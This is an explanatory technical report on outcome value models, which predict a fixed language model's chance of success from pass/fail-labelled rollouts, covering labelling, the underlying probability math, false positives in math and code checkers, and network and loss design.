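# Outcome value models: predicting a language model's success from pass/fail labels

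## The setting: a fixed generator, sampled attempts and pass/fail labels

An outcome value model is a neural network that takes the text a language model has written so far on a task and outputs a single number estimating how likely the language model is to succeed. To train one, engineers collect many complete attempts by a language model and label each as a success or a failure, without marking the individual steps. The language model stays unchanged throughout. The value model can then rank several completed attempts at the same task, or score attempts in progress so that computing time goes to the promising ones. The method grew out of work on school mathematics problems in 2021, and developers now apply it to agents that search documents or repair software.

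### How a language model writes an attempt

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In their example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The model then samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens the model has added so far.

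Because each step involves a random draw, the same prompt yields different attempts. In the example, the continuation starts with "all the" about 34% of the time (0.44 × 0.77), so about two thirds of attempts differ from it within the first two tokens. Each different token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. A complete attempt sampled this way is called a rollout, and the language model that produces it is called the generator, or the policy in reinforcement learning. The generator's success rate on a problem, written p, is the share of its rollouts that succeed. If it solves a problem in 30 of 100 rollouts, its p for that problem is roughly 0.3.

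A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. The network first computes a raw score s(w) for each candidate token w, and the temperature T enters when software converts the scores into probabilities. The formula in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides is

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens w′. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the network learned them. If the four words above were the only candidates, lowering T to 0.5 would raise "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and cut "that" from 0.08 to 0.02, while raising T to 2 would bring them to 0.35 and 0.15. Temperature 0 means always taking the most probable token.

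In practice, temperature 0 often fails to give the same text every time, though in principle it should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines, reports that one open model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. The answers differed because a server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. This variation is a nuisance for anyone who needs reproducible output, but it is no substitute for sampling, so engineers who want varied attempts set the temperature above 0.

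### How an attempt gets its label

A checker assigns each finished rollout an outcome label, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The checker can be a program, a test suite or a person.

For math problems, the usual checker compares an attempt's final answer with a reference answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems with worked solutions. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The reference answer is 6 cookies each, and any attempt that ends in 6 gets the label 1, regardless of its reasoning. As Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged, some attempts with faulty reasoning therefore count as successes.

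The reference answer can also be wrong. In another of the paper's sample problems, Tina has 36 sodas for a party of six, where three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. The correct answer is that 14 are left, but the reference solution mistakenly adds an extra 3 to the number of sodas drunk and gets 11, so the checker would fail a correct attempt. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of problems have errors this serious.

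For code, the checker runs tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a coding agent (a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands) a reported fault in a real software project. The agent works alone until it submits a change. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling rule in which the whole session gets a single label, and it counts as a success if the attempt satisfies the external checker, for instance by passing the unit tests. Tests can give wrong results too. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found both false passes and false failures in evaluations of this kind.

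Agents that answer questions by searching need a slightly looser comparison, since a correct answer can take several forms. In *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a judge compared each submitted answer with the reference and recorded a 1 or a 0. Long reports have no single right answer. *KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) graded biomedical reports from 0 to 1 by the key facts they contained. To select training questions, it then separated passes from failures with a cut-off of 0.6 in one round and 0.7 in the next. A graded score can always be turned into a pass/fail label this way, but the engineers choose the cut-off.

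### Why learn a scorer when a checker exists

The checker usually needs information that is available only during training. To compare final answers, it needs the reference answer, and a user who already had that answer would have no reason to ask the language model. Zhou and colleagues therefore use reference answers only to produce labels, not as input to their value model.

Software is similar. A benchmark comes with tests for faults that have already been repaired, but a new fault has no such tests. Hu and Chong observe in *SWE-Critix* (2026) that deployed coding agents often have no ready evaluator to define success. *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), a post by the developers of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, makes the same point about everyday programming, where goals shift during a session and success often depends on whether the work survives review. Wang and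 colleagues collected about 152,000 units of work from real user sessions. They could link only 6% to a pull request (a proposed change that a project's maintainers accept or reject) and only 4% to a measure of how much of the agent's code remained in the final version.

Unfinished attempts are a harder problem, because no checker can label them even in the laboratory. Half a solution has no final answer to check, and the tests for a bug fix run only after the agent has submitted it, when the computation is already done. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human developers reviewed, Yao and colleagues found that eight complete attempts by Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 25 million tokens per task. A value model can estimate the chance of success at any point in an attempt, but training it still requires finished attempts.

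For some tasks, a reliable checker is also available when the system is in use. A learned scorer then adds little to the ranking of finished attempts, because running the checker shows which ones are correct. The scorer may still save money by stopping bad attempts early.

### Why the generator stays fixed

Engineers keep the generator frozen while they train and use the value model, which means they do not update its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They do this mainly because the labels depend on the generator. A label of 0 means that a particular generator, sampled at a particular temperature, went on to fail. A stronger generator might have completed the same half-written solution correctly, and a weaker one might have failed even after a good start. If engineers keep training the generator, the old labels gradually stop describing it.

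A generator can be trained before it is frozen. The Databricks team first improved its search agent with reinforcement learning, then sampled the rollouts used to train the value model.

Sampling and checking rollouts takes a lot of computation, especially when each rollout is a long session with tools. As long as the generator does not change, researchers can reuse the same labelled rollouts to train many value models of different sizes and designs.

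The generator may also be fixed because developers do not have its weights. In April 2025, OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* described a system that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its generator, which Anthropic offers only as a service. OpenHands could sample from the model repeatedly but could not retrain it. A value model that takes only text as input works under that restriction.

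### Ranking finished attempts and steering unfinished ones

The simpler way to use the scores is to rank finished attempts. The generator writes N attempts at one problem, the value model scores each at its last token, and the system returns the attempt with the highest score. This method is called best-of-N, and a learned model that scores finished attempts is called a verifier. The possible gain depends on how often at least one of the N attempts is correct. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with Nemotron 3 Ultra, picking one of eight attempts at random solved 58.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 76.2%, so a ranker could add at most 17.6 percentage points. When attempts end in short answers that can coincide, the system can instead use a weighted vote, in which it adds up the scores of all attempts that share an answer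 and returns the answer with the highest total.

Steering, or guided decoding, uses the scores before an attempt is complete. The generator proposes several continuations of the same prefix, the value model scores them, and the system keeps the better ones and drops the rest. This is most appealing when attempts are long and early errors do the most damage. Yao and colleagues describe how a coding agent's wrong first guess about a fault changes which files it inspects and which edits look plausible, so that later steps reinforce the mistake. Choosing among complete attempts cannot help if all of them went wrong in the first few steps. However, steering is harder for the value model, which must distinguish good prefixes from bad ones before the outcome is clear.

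### From word problems to agents

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know why large language models did so badly at problems that a bright middle-school student can solve, and what would help. For their baseline, they fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 worked solutions and took a single answer for each problem at temperature 0. Their alternative had three steps.

1. Fine-tune the generator on the worked solutions, but only for two passes through the data.
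2. Sample 100 attempts from it for each training problem, and label each attempt by its final answer.
3. Train a second network, the verifier, for one pass on the labelled attempts.

The researchers kept the fine-tuning in the first step short to preserve variety in the generator's samples. With more passes, its single guesses kept improving, but its samples became too alike, and the chance that at least one of 100 was right fell sharply. They sampled at temperature 0.7 for the same reason. The second step produced roughly 750,000 labelled solutions, whereas the dataset supplied only one worked solution per problem. In the third step, the verifier learned to predict success after every token, not just at the end, which makes it a value model as this report uses the term.

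At test time the system sampled 100 attempts per problem and returned the one that the verifier scored highest. With the full training set, a generator with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. Cobbe and colleagues equated the gain to a roughly thirtyfold increase in model size. The comparison somewhat favors the smaller system, because it wrote 100 solutions per problem and the larger one wrote only one. The advantage disappeared when there were few training problems, and accuracy declined when the verifier ranked more than about 400 attempts.

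Shen, Yin and colleagues (2021) independently arrived at a similar idea in *Generate & Rank*. They also worked on mathematical word problems, but their generator wrote bare mathematical expressions instead of prose explanations, and they trained one network to generate and rank at the same time. Cobbe and colleagues used separate networks to keep the generator from overfitting its training examples, though they thought a combined model was possible in principle. The later systems described here also used separate networks.

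The Databricks search agent closely follows the 2021 method. Its value model is fine-tuned from a 4-billion-parameter language model on rollouts labelled right or wrong. At each step the agent proposes two candidates, and the system continues with the higher-scoring one. Several such searches run in parallel, and a weighted vote decides among their answers. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that take many searches to answer, the combination reached 70.4% accuracy. It beat a plain majority vote over the same searches, so the scores helped beyond counting answers.

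In coding, OpenHands reported in 2025 that its system's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five, using a value model trained on unit-test results. Part of the gain may have come from a separate step, in which the system discarded changes that failed regression and reproduction tests before using the value model's scores. By March 2026 OpenHands had built a successor into its developer kit and command-line tool, where it picks among attempts or accepts one as soon as its score is high enough. The successor learns from real users' sessions and descriptions of the agent's behaviour as well as test results.

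Zhou and colleagues departed furthest from the original method. They trained one value model on rollouts from several frozen search agents and reused it to guide different agents. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 41.7% for an agent with a 4-billion-parameter model. A second network predicted what each proposed search would return before the agent ran it, so the gain was not due to the value model alone. The value model's scores also differ in meaning from Cobbe's, because Zhou and colleagues reduced the label of a successful attempt at points far from its end. A low score can therefore mean either that failure is likely or that much work remains.

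## What the score means: the chance that this generator succeeds from here

The number a value model outputs is an estimate of a probability. Write s for a prefix and π for the generator, including its temperature and any limits on length or tools. The value of the prefix is

V(s) = P(the finished attempt succeeds | the text so far is s and π writes the rest)

Before the generator has written anything, s is just the prompt and V(s) equals the success rate p. Once the attempt is finished, there is nothing left to generate, so V(s) equals the outcome label, 1 or 0. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) use the same definition but count a response as a success if it contains nothing unsafe. They write V^q for the value when another generator, q, continues the text.

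### A worked example

Suppose a problem has two possible first steps. The generator chooses step A 80% of the time and then succeeds in 5% of attempts. It chooses step B 20% of the time and then succeeds in 60%. In 100 rollouts we would expect these counts:

| First step | Rollouts | Successes | Failures | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 76 | 0.05 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |
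| Either | 100 | 16 | 84 | 0.16 |

The value before the first step is the average of the values after it, weighted by how often the generator takes each step: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. The same rule holds at every prefix:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) V(s + a)

where the sum runs over possible next steps a, and s + a is the prefix with that step added. This is a simple case of the Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, which *RREDCoT* (2026) writes out in full for language models that reason in text. It is simple here because adding a step to the text has only one possible result, and only the end of the attempt earns a reward.

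The value therefore cannot rise or fall on average as the generator writes. Step B raises it by 0.44 and step A lowers it by 0.11, but A is four times as common, so the changes cancel on average. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows that the changes over one complete attempt add up to the label minus p. If an attempt starts with A and still succeeds, its value drops from 0.16 to 0.05 and must then gain 0.95 over the remaining steps.

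*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much each step changes the chance of success. A step multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its frequency in successful attempts to its frequency in failed ones. Step B occurs in 12 of the 16 successes (75%) and 8 of the 84 failures (9.5%), a ratio of about 7.9. The odds before the step are 16 to 84, or 0.19, and multiplying by 7.9 gives 1.5, which is a probability of 0.60. To estimate value, then, a network has to learn which text is more common in successful attempts than in failed ones.

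### Why copied labels yield a probability

Engineers copy each rollout's pass/fail label to every token, rather than labeling each token with its value, the generator's chance of succeeding from there. Even a promising prefix therefore gets the target 0 if the attempt later failed. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, proved that a network trained on these labels with squared error nevertheless learns the value.

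Take one prefix x and collect all the training rollouts that pass through it. Suppose there are n of them and k succeed. If the network gives x the score v, these rollouts contribute

k(v − 1)² + (n − k)v²

to the total loss at x. The derivative with respect to v is 2k(v − 1) + 2(n − k)v, which simplifies to 2(nv − k). It is zero at v = k/n, and because the loss is an upward-opening parabola, this is its minimum. The best score is therefore the share of rollouts through x that succeeded, and as n grows, that share approaches V(x).

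After step A, n is 80 and k is 4, so the best single score is 0.05, even though each of the 80 targets is 0 or 1. That score gives a loss of 3.8, compared with 4.0 for always predicting failure and about 4.8 for giving A the overall success rate of 0.16. Although every prefix of an attempt gets that attempt's label, the prefixes can differ in their chance of success, because each one also occurs, at least in principle, in other attempts with other labels.

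Many engineers use cross-entropy instead. The loss at x is then

−k log v − (n − k) log(1 − v)

and its derivative is −k/v + (n − k)/(1 − v). Setting this to zero gives k(1 − v) = (n − k)v, and again v = k/n. The two losses differ in how they treat confident mistakes. If the network scores a prefix at 0.01 and the attempt succeeds, squared error charges 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. Cross-entropy charges 4.6, and the charge grows without limit as the score approaches zero.

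Some losses, such as absolute error, lack this property. The total absolute error is k(1 − v) + (n − k)v, which is a straight line in v, so its minimum is at v = 0 or v = 1. The best score would be 0 after step A and 1 after step B, instead of the probability of success after each step.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the network's score for each prefix can be set independently. A real network uses the same weights for all prefixes, so improving one score can worsen another, and a small network may not be able to represent the values accurately.

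The proof also requires many rollouts through each prefix. The training set has many for the first few tokens, but a long prefix usually occurs only once. Then n is 1, k/n is either 0 or 1, and a network that minimised the training loss perfectly would memorise the labels. The network gives useful probabilities only because it treats similar prefixes alike and so averages over their labels. The proof doesn't show how well it does this, so that has to be measured by experiment.

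Finally, the continuations must come from the generator named in the definition, and engineers must not select them by outcome. If they discarded most failures, k/n would be too high. The prefixes could in theory come from elsewhere, as long as this generator finished them. In practice, they should resemble the prefixes the network will score later, because training reduces error mainly on prefixes like those in the training data.

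Wang, Li and colleagues tested how closely trained networks follow the true value. They held an 8-billion-parameter generator fixed, sampled many continuations from several points in its mathematical solutions, and used the success rates as reference values. They then measured how often each network correctly predicted whether the value rose or fell between neighbouring points. A standard network was right 50.5% of the time when trained with squared error and 50.7% with cross-entropy, about the same as guessing. A network that computes each score by summing contributions from earlier tokens was right 52.7% of the time.

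Those results concern small movements within one attempt. A network can miss them and still tell good finished attempts from bad ones, as the verifier in the 2021 GSM8K experiments did. But the results are a reason not to treat a rise or fall in the score as proof that the latest step helped or hurt. Mathematical guarantees about the true value may also fail for a learned estimate. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often a safety filter interferes with responses that would have been safe anyway, but the proof requires the true value. For a learned score, they instead set the filter's threshold using a separate set of safe responses.

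### Value and the correctness of the steps so far

A prefix can be free of errors and still have no chance of success. In Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, a generator might begin with 4 − 3 = 1. This step is correct and within the rules, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which cannot make 24, so the value is 0 however capable the generator is. Starting with 3 × 4 = 12 is equally correct and leaves 12, 1 and 2, which easily make 24 as 12 × 2 × 1.

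How often a valid step also helps reach the answer depends on the task. Yu and colleagues labelled steps once for validity alone and once for being both valid and helpful. The two sets of labels agreed 98.6% of the time in GSM8K, because a correct step in a school word problem nearly always leads towards the solution, but only 56.9% of the time in Game of 24. A scorer that learned only validity therefore steered solutions well in GSM8K and badly in Game of 24.

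A prefix can also contain an error and still have a high value. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that finds x = −5 when the correct result is x = 5. The question asks for |x|, so the final answer is still right. If the generator reliably takes the absolute value from there, the value of the prefix is close to 1. A generator may also correct an earlier mistake. A value model should then give the flawed prefix a high score, because the score predicts how the attempt will end.

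### Value and quality in general

Suppose step A in the worked example starts a good proof that this generator finishes only 5% of the time, but a stronger generator finishes 90% of the time. The correct value of the same text is then 0.05 for this generator and 0.90 for the stronger one. A system using the weaker generator should prefer step B, even if a mathematician would call A the better idea, while a system using the stronger one might prefer A.

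The score also depends on how hard the problem is. A clumsy start on an easy problem can have a value of 0.9 and an excellent start on a hard one 0.1, so scores from different problems are a poor guide to which attempt shows better work. The label records only whether the attempt succeeded. If two patches for a bug both pass the tests, both get a 1, even if one is clear and the other will be hard to maintain.

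### Value and the scorer's confidence

A score of 0.02 is a firm prediction of failure, not a sign that the value model is unsure. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret. The generator may succeed in half of its continuations from that prefix, or the value model may be unable to distinguish good prefixes from bad ones and so give both the average score.

The worked example shows the second case. Suppose a network cannot distinguish step A from step B. It then minimises its loss by scoring both 16/100, or 0.16, although their true values are 0.05 and 0.60. Engineers cannot detect this from the score alone, because a prefix whose true value is 0.16 would get the same score. They can check by sampling more continuations from each prefix. About 5 successes in 100 after A and 60 in 100 after B would show that the network had failed to distinguish two different situations.

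The balance between these causes changes during an attempt. Early on, much of the uncertainty comes from the random draws the generator has yet to make. At the last token, no draws remain and the true value is 0 or 1, so a score of 0.7 reflects only the network's limited ability to check the work. If the network is well calibrated, about 70% of the finished attempts it scores at 0.7 are successes.

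### When a label of 1 comes from bad work

Researchers call an attempt that earns a 1 despite faulty work a false positive. A value model trained on labels that include false positives estimates the chance that the checker will accept the attempt, which can be higher than the chance that the work is sound. If half of the 12 successes after step B used faulty reasoning, 30% of attempts after B would be sound, but the best score would still be 0.60.

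A prefix that leads to a blind guess has a low value, even if the guess turns out to be right. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess succeeds about once in a thousand tries and the prefix before it has a value of about 0.001. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* argues more broadly that a derivation raises the chance of success each time it rules out wrong candidates, while trying candidates one by one raises it little until a guess is correct. Outcome labels therefore favour sound reasoning to the extent that it succeeds more often.

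Outcome value models do not penalise a shortcut that works reliably. Mang and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model sometimes wrote confused steps and then suddenly stated the correct result, a jump they call a miracle step. To test whether the model could reach the answer without reasoning, they made it answer directly and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them 83% of the time on problems where the model had produced miracle steps, against 63% on problems with other kinds of false positive. The researchers think the model had probably memorised some answers during its original training. In such cases the chance of success may be substantial even when the written reasoning is poor.

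Training a generator on outcomes can also weaken the link between its reasoning and its answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 40 tasks. On 19 of them, its answers came to depend less on its written reasoning. By the end of training, cutting the reasoning short made little difference to the answer on 18 of the 40. On tasks like these, the intermediate text gives a value model little evidence about whether the attempt will succeed.

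#### How common false positives are in mathematics and physics

Studies from 2025 found many false positives, which are correct final answers reached through flawed reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found them in general and mathematics-specialised models and on problems of varying difficulty, and sampling more attempts did not remove them. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human graders judged the reasoning sound in 49.6% of 117 correct answers to olympiad-type problems. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), 59.5% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 came with a valid proof, and other models with similar answer accuracy did considerably better.

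Stronger models produced fewer false positives, even on questions chosen to provoke them. Mang and colleagues assembled 32 questions on which every correct answer from their small baseline model had been a false positive. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, 4 with unsound solutions, while o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 with unsound solutions. Because the questions were chosen to be difficult, these rates would overstate the problem on ordinary questions.

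*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) separates harmless errors from serious ones in solutions to 79 hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a real error. In eight of these, the model corrected the error or made it while exploring an idea; in seven, it was in a side remark; and in another seven, it was a calculation slip that could not change the answer. The other two, about 1% of the 154, lacked a valid argument. One of them claimed that two quantities were exactly equal, when they were about 11.79 and 11.85, but its answer was still correct because the question asked how many such quantities were below 14.

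Different grading standards, as well as progress, could explain the fall from about half to 1%. Graders of proofs can reject a solution for leaving out a justification, whereas Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as false merely because it lacked support. On demanding tasks, models still do better on final answers than on full arguments. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, lists GPT-5.4 at 75% on final answers and 49% on complete solutions, although the two figures cover different sets of questions. For exact-answer questions, faulty reference answers may be the larger source of bad labels. When Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions closely, they judged 16 of the supplied answers to be wrong or physically unsound.

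#### False positives in code

In mathematics, a false positive usually has the right answer but a wrong argument, while in code the program itself is wrong but passes the tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran patches from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original ones. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor searched for inputs on which passing patches behaved differently from the reference repair, and rejected 26.8% of the patches.

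Some of those rejected patches may be acceptable, because stricter tests are sometimes wrong too. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team found 53 tasks whose new tests were tied to details of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined 2,821 attempts by a small model at short Python exercises that had passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. About 48% were really wrong, and the rest did not clearly contain a bug. The share may differ for large software projects, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating every rejection as a false positive.

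Zhang also points out that these errors are not random, since a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. If a checker flipped 10% of labels at random, the best scores in the worked example would move from 0.05 to 0.14 for step A and from 0.60 to 0.58 for step B, leaving B well ahead. But if 48 of the 76 failed rollouts after A submitted the same wrong program and the tests accepted it, A would score 52/80, or 0.65, and overtake B. More rollouts would only reinforce the wrong ranking.

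Tests can also fail correct work. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, another software benchmark, whose developers revised 102 of 731 tasks. In 75 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required particular strings, types or orderings that the task did not mention. A value model trained on labels from such tests would learn to give low scores to valid repairs that differ from the reference solution.

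## How the scoring network is built and trained

A value model is usually a language model with a different output. In an ordinary language model, a stack of layers called the trunk processes the text and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token. An output layer, the head, then turns the hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A value model keeps this kind of trunk, but its head outputs a single number. Engineers must also choose which trunk to start from, which tokens to train on and how to penalise errors.

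### The head

Cobbe and colleagues barely changed the network. They reserved one special token in the vocabulary and computed the score from its logit z:

v = gz + b

The gain g and the bias b are two extra trained numbers. The same network can both score answers and predict text, because all the other logits are still available for text prediction.

A linear layer replaces the vocabulary logits altogether. If h is the hidden state at a token, a list of d numbers, the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is

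V = w · h + b

where w is a list of d trained weights. The two designs are close relatives, because a logit is itself a weighted sum of the hidden state.

A small multi-layer head has an intermediate layer that lets it respond to combinations of features. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put a two-layer head on a trunk with 1.5 billion parameters and hidden states of 1,536 numbers. A linear layer would have roughly 1,500 weights. Their head has about 2.4 million, which is still less than 0.2% of the network.

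A head's raw output can be any number. Engineers usually convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns 0 into 0.5, 2 into 0.88 and −2 into 0.12.

### The trunk

When the generator's weights are available, a copy of the generator is a natural starting point for the scoring network. Cobbe and colleagues found that starting the verifier from the generator worked slightly better than starting it from the underlying pretrained model. They suspect that a network that already models the generator's writing can score it more accurately. Training updates only the copy.

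Training a whole network can take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues used 128 H100 processors for 24 hours. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of trained weights by freezing each large weight matrix W and learning a correction from two narrow matrices, B and A. The layer then uses W + (α/r)BA, where r is the width of the narrow matrices and α sets the size of the correction. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and r = 16, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, or 1.6% of the number in W. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, trained value models this way in a few hours each on one H200 processor. But much of the difference in computation comes from the data, since Hu's team trained on about 117,000 short responses and Wang's on 2.5 million long ones.

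The value model can also be a separate, smaller language model. *KARL* reports that a 4-billion-parameter model was enough to steer its larger search agent. This fits an older result from Cobbe and colleagues, who varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They concluded that the verifier may often rely on rough cues instead of checking thoroughly. The larger generator may also have helped by writing more correct attempts, which makes it easier for any verifier to pick a correct one.

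### Leaving the generator's layers untouched

Engineers can also train only a head and feed it the generator's own hidden states, often called activations. The generator already computes these while generating text, so scoring adds almost no computation. This works only if the hidden states already contain information about success.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* that a model's hidden states carry information about whether its solution is correct. They averaged the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B over each of its solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A linear classifier using these averages distinguished correct from incorrect solutions about 80% of the time, whichever layer the states came from. The model solves roughly half of such problems, so guessing would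 be right about half the time.

Their full scorer, SWIFT, joins the hidden states from all layers at token t and computes two numbers from them with a linear layer: a score r_t and a weight g_t between 0 and 1. The score of the whole attempt is the weighted average

R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

SWIFT has at most 300,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on eight attempts at each of 6,000 problems per dataset, then used it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 attempts by three small generators. Average accuracy on MATH was 57.5%, compared with 51.1% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model they fine-tuned on the same kind of data. SWIFT's lead was smaller on the school problems of GSM8K, at 89.0% to 88.4%, and the fine-tuned model was more accurate in some settings.

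This comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing the layers, because the 7-billion-parameter model was not a copy of any of the generators and the researchers trained it with its original loss, not SWIFT's.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear head with a separate value model the size of the generator, both trained on the same rollouts. The comparison covered four generators with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, on tasks including mathematics, code and tool use. The linear head was competitive with the separate model and often more accurate, and replacing it with a multi-layer head did not improve the correlation with measured success rates. But both scorers predicted the success rate p for the whole problem, not the value of a prefix. The linear head also had the advantage of reading hidden states from a sample rollout and measures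 of the generator's uncertainty, which the separate model did not receive.

In *Prune as You Generate*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a two-layer head to a generator's hidden states to score unfinished attempts, and blocked the head's training signal from reaching the generator. After 512 tokens, the head's scores already correlated with final success about as well as they did later in the attempt. The scores also separated successes from failures better than a measure of the generator's confidence in its tokens. The raw scores were not reliable probabilities, partly because the generator was still in training, so the team grouped them into bins and estimated each bin's chance of success from earlier rollouts.

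*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a head trained directly on final labels may learn to recognise easy questions instead of judging progress. Recognising an easy question helps to predict p, but not to choose between two attempts at that question. The paper contrasts direct training with temporal-difference learning, which trains the score at each token to match the network's own score at the next token. Only the last score is trained directly on the label. However, errors in later scores then become errors in the targets for earlier ones.

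A linear head takes little compute to train, so it is a reasonable first choice when the generator's weights are available. None of these experiments directly compares its accuracy with that of a fine-tuned copy of the generator on the same prefixes.

### Every token or only the last

A network that only ranks finished attempts needs to predict the outcome only once, at the last token. Cobbe and colleagues compared this design with one that makes a prediction after every token of the solution.

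The every-token verifier learned more slowly at first, because predicting success from a partial solution is harder and the labels are noisier. It eventually overtook the last-token verifier, which soon began to overfit, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting throughout the solution encourages the network to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the right answer to each training problem.

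Dropout randomly switches off part of the network at each training step, which makes memorising harder. With 20% dropout, the last-token verifier performed about as well as the every-token verifier, which gained only slightly from dropout. GPT-3's original training had not used dropout, so the team first gave the models some extra pretraining with it.

The result gives little reason to prefer every-token training if the network will only rank finished attempts and the last-token version has enough dropout. Every-token training is safer for steering because a last-token network is never trained to score unfinished text.

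### Three ways to write the loss

Let y be the outcome label, v_t the score at token t and T the number of tokens in the attempt on which the network trains. The squared-error loss for one attempt is

L = (1/T) Σ (v_t − y)²

and binary cross-entropy is

L = −(1/T) Σ [y log v_t + (1 − y) log(1 − v_t)]

Wang and colleagues treat the task as classification with three outcomes: incorrect, correct and incomplete. An attempt is incomplete if it reaches the length limit, which was 16,384 tokens in their experiments. The network gives each outcome a probability at every token, and if c is the actual outcome the loss is

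L = −(1/T) Σ log q_t(c)

The value is the probability the network gives to "correct". If the network gives 0.3 to incorrect, 0.5 to correct and 0.2 to incomplete, the value is 0.5, and the loss at that token is 1.20 if the attempt turns out incorrect, 0.69 if correct and 1.61 if incomplete. A binary label would treat incorrect and incomplete attempts alike. The third class may help the network because an attempt that keeps repeating itself can look different from one that is moving quickly toward a wrong answer. Incomplete attempts were common here, with as many as half of the small generator's attempts hitting the limit.

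### Averaging and masking

All three formulas average over the tokens of an attempt. Wang and colleagues justify training at every position by noting that the text after any point in a rollout is still a continuation by the same generator, so each position gives another training example. They found that training this way was important for performance.

Dividing by T gives every attempt the same total weight. *KARL* uses a plain sum, so an attempt with ten times as many tokens has ten times the influence. But dividing by T also gives each token in a shorter attempt more weight. Suppose two attempts share a prefix, and one succeeds after 4,000 tokens while the other fails after 16,000. Each token of the short attempt then has four times the weight, and the best score for the shared prefix is 0.8, compared with 0.5 under a plain sum. If failures tend to run longer than successes, averaging is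 likely to make scores on early prefixes somewhat too high, so it is worth checking them against observed success rates.

Some tokens should be left out of the loss. Cobbe and colleagues excluded the question's tokens. Wang's team started many rollouts from prefixes written by other models and applied the loss only to the part their chosen generator wrote, because otherwise the scores would mix two generators' chances of success.

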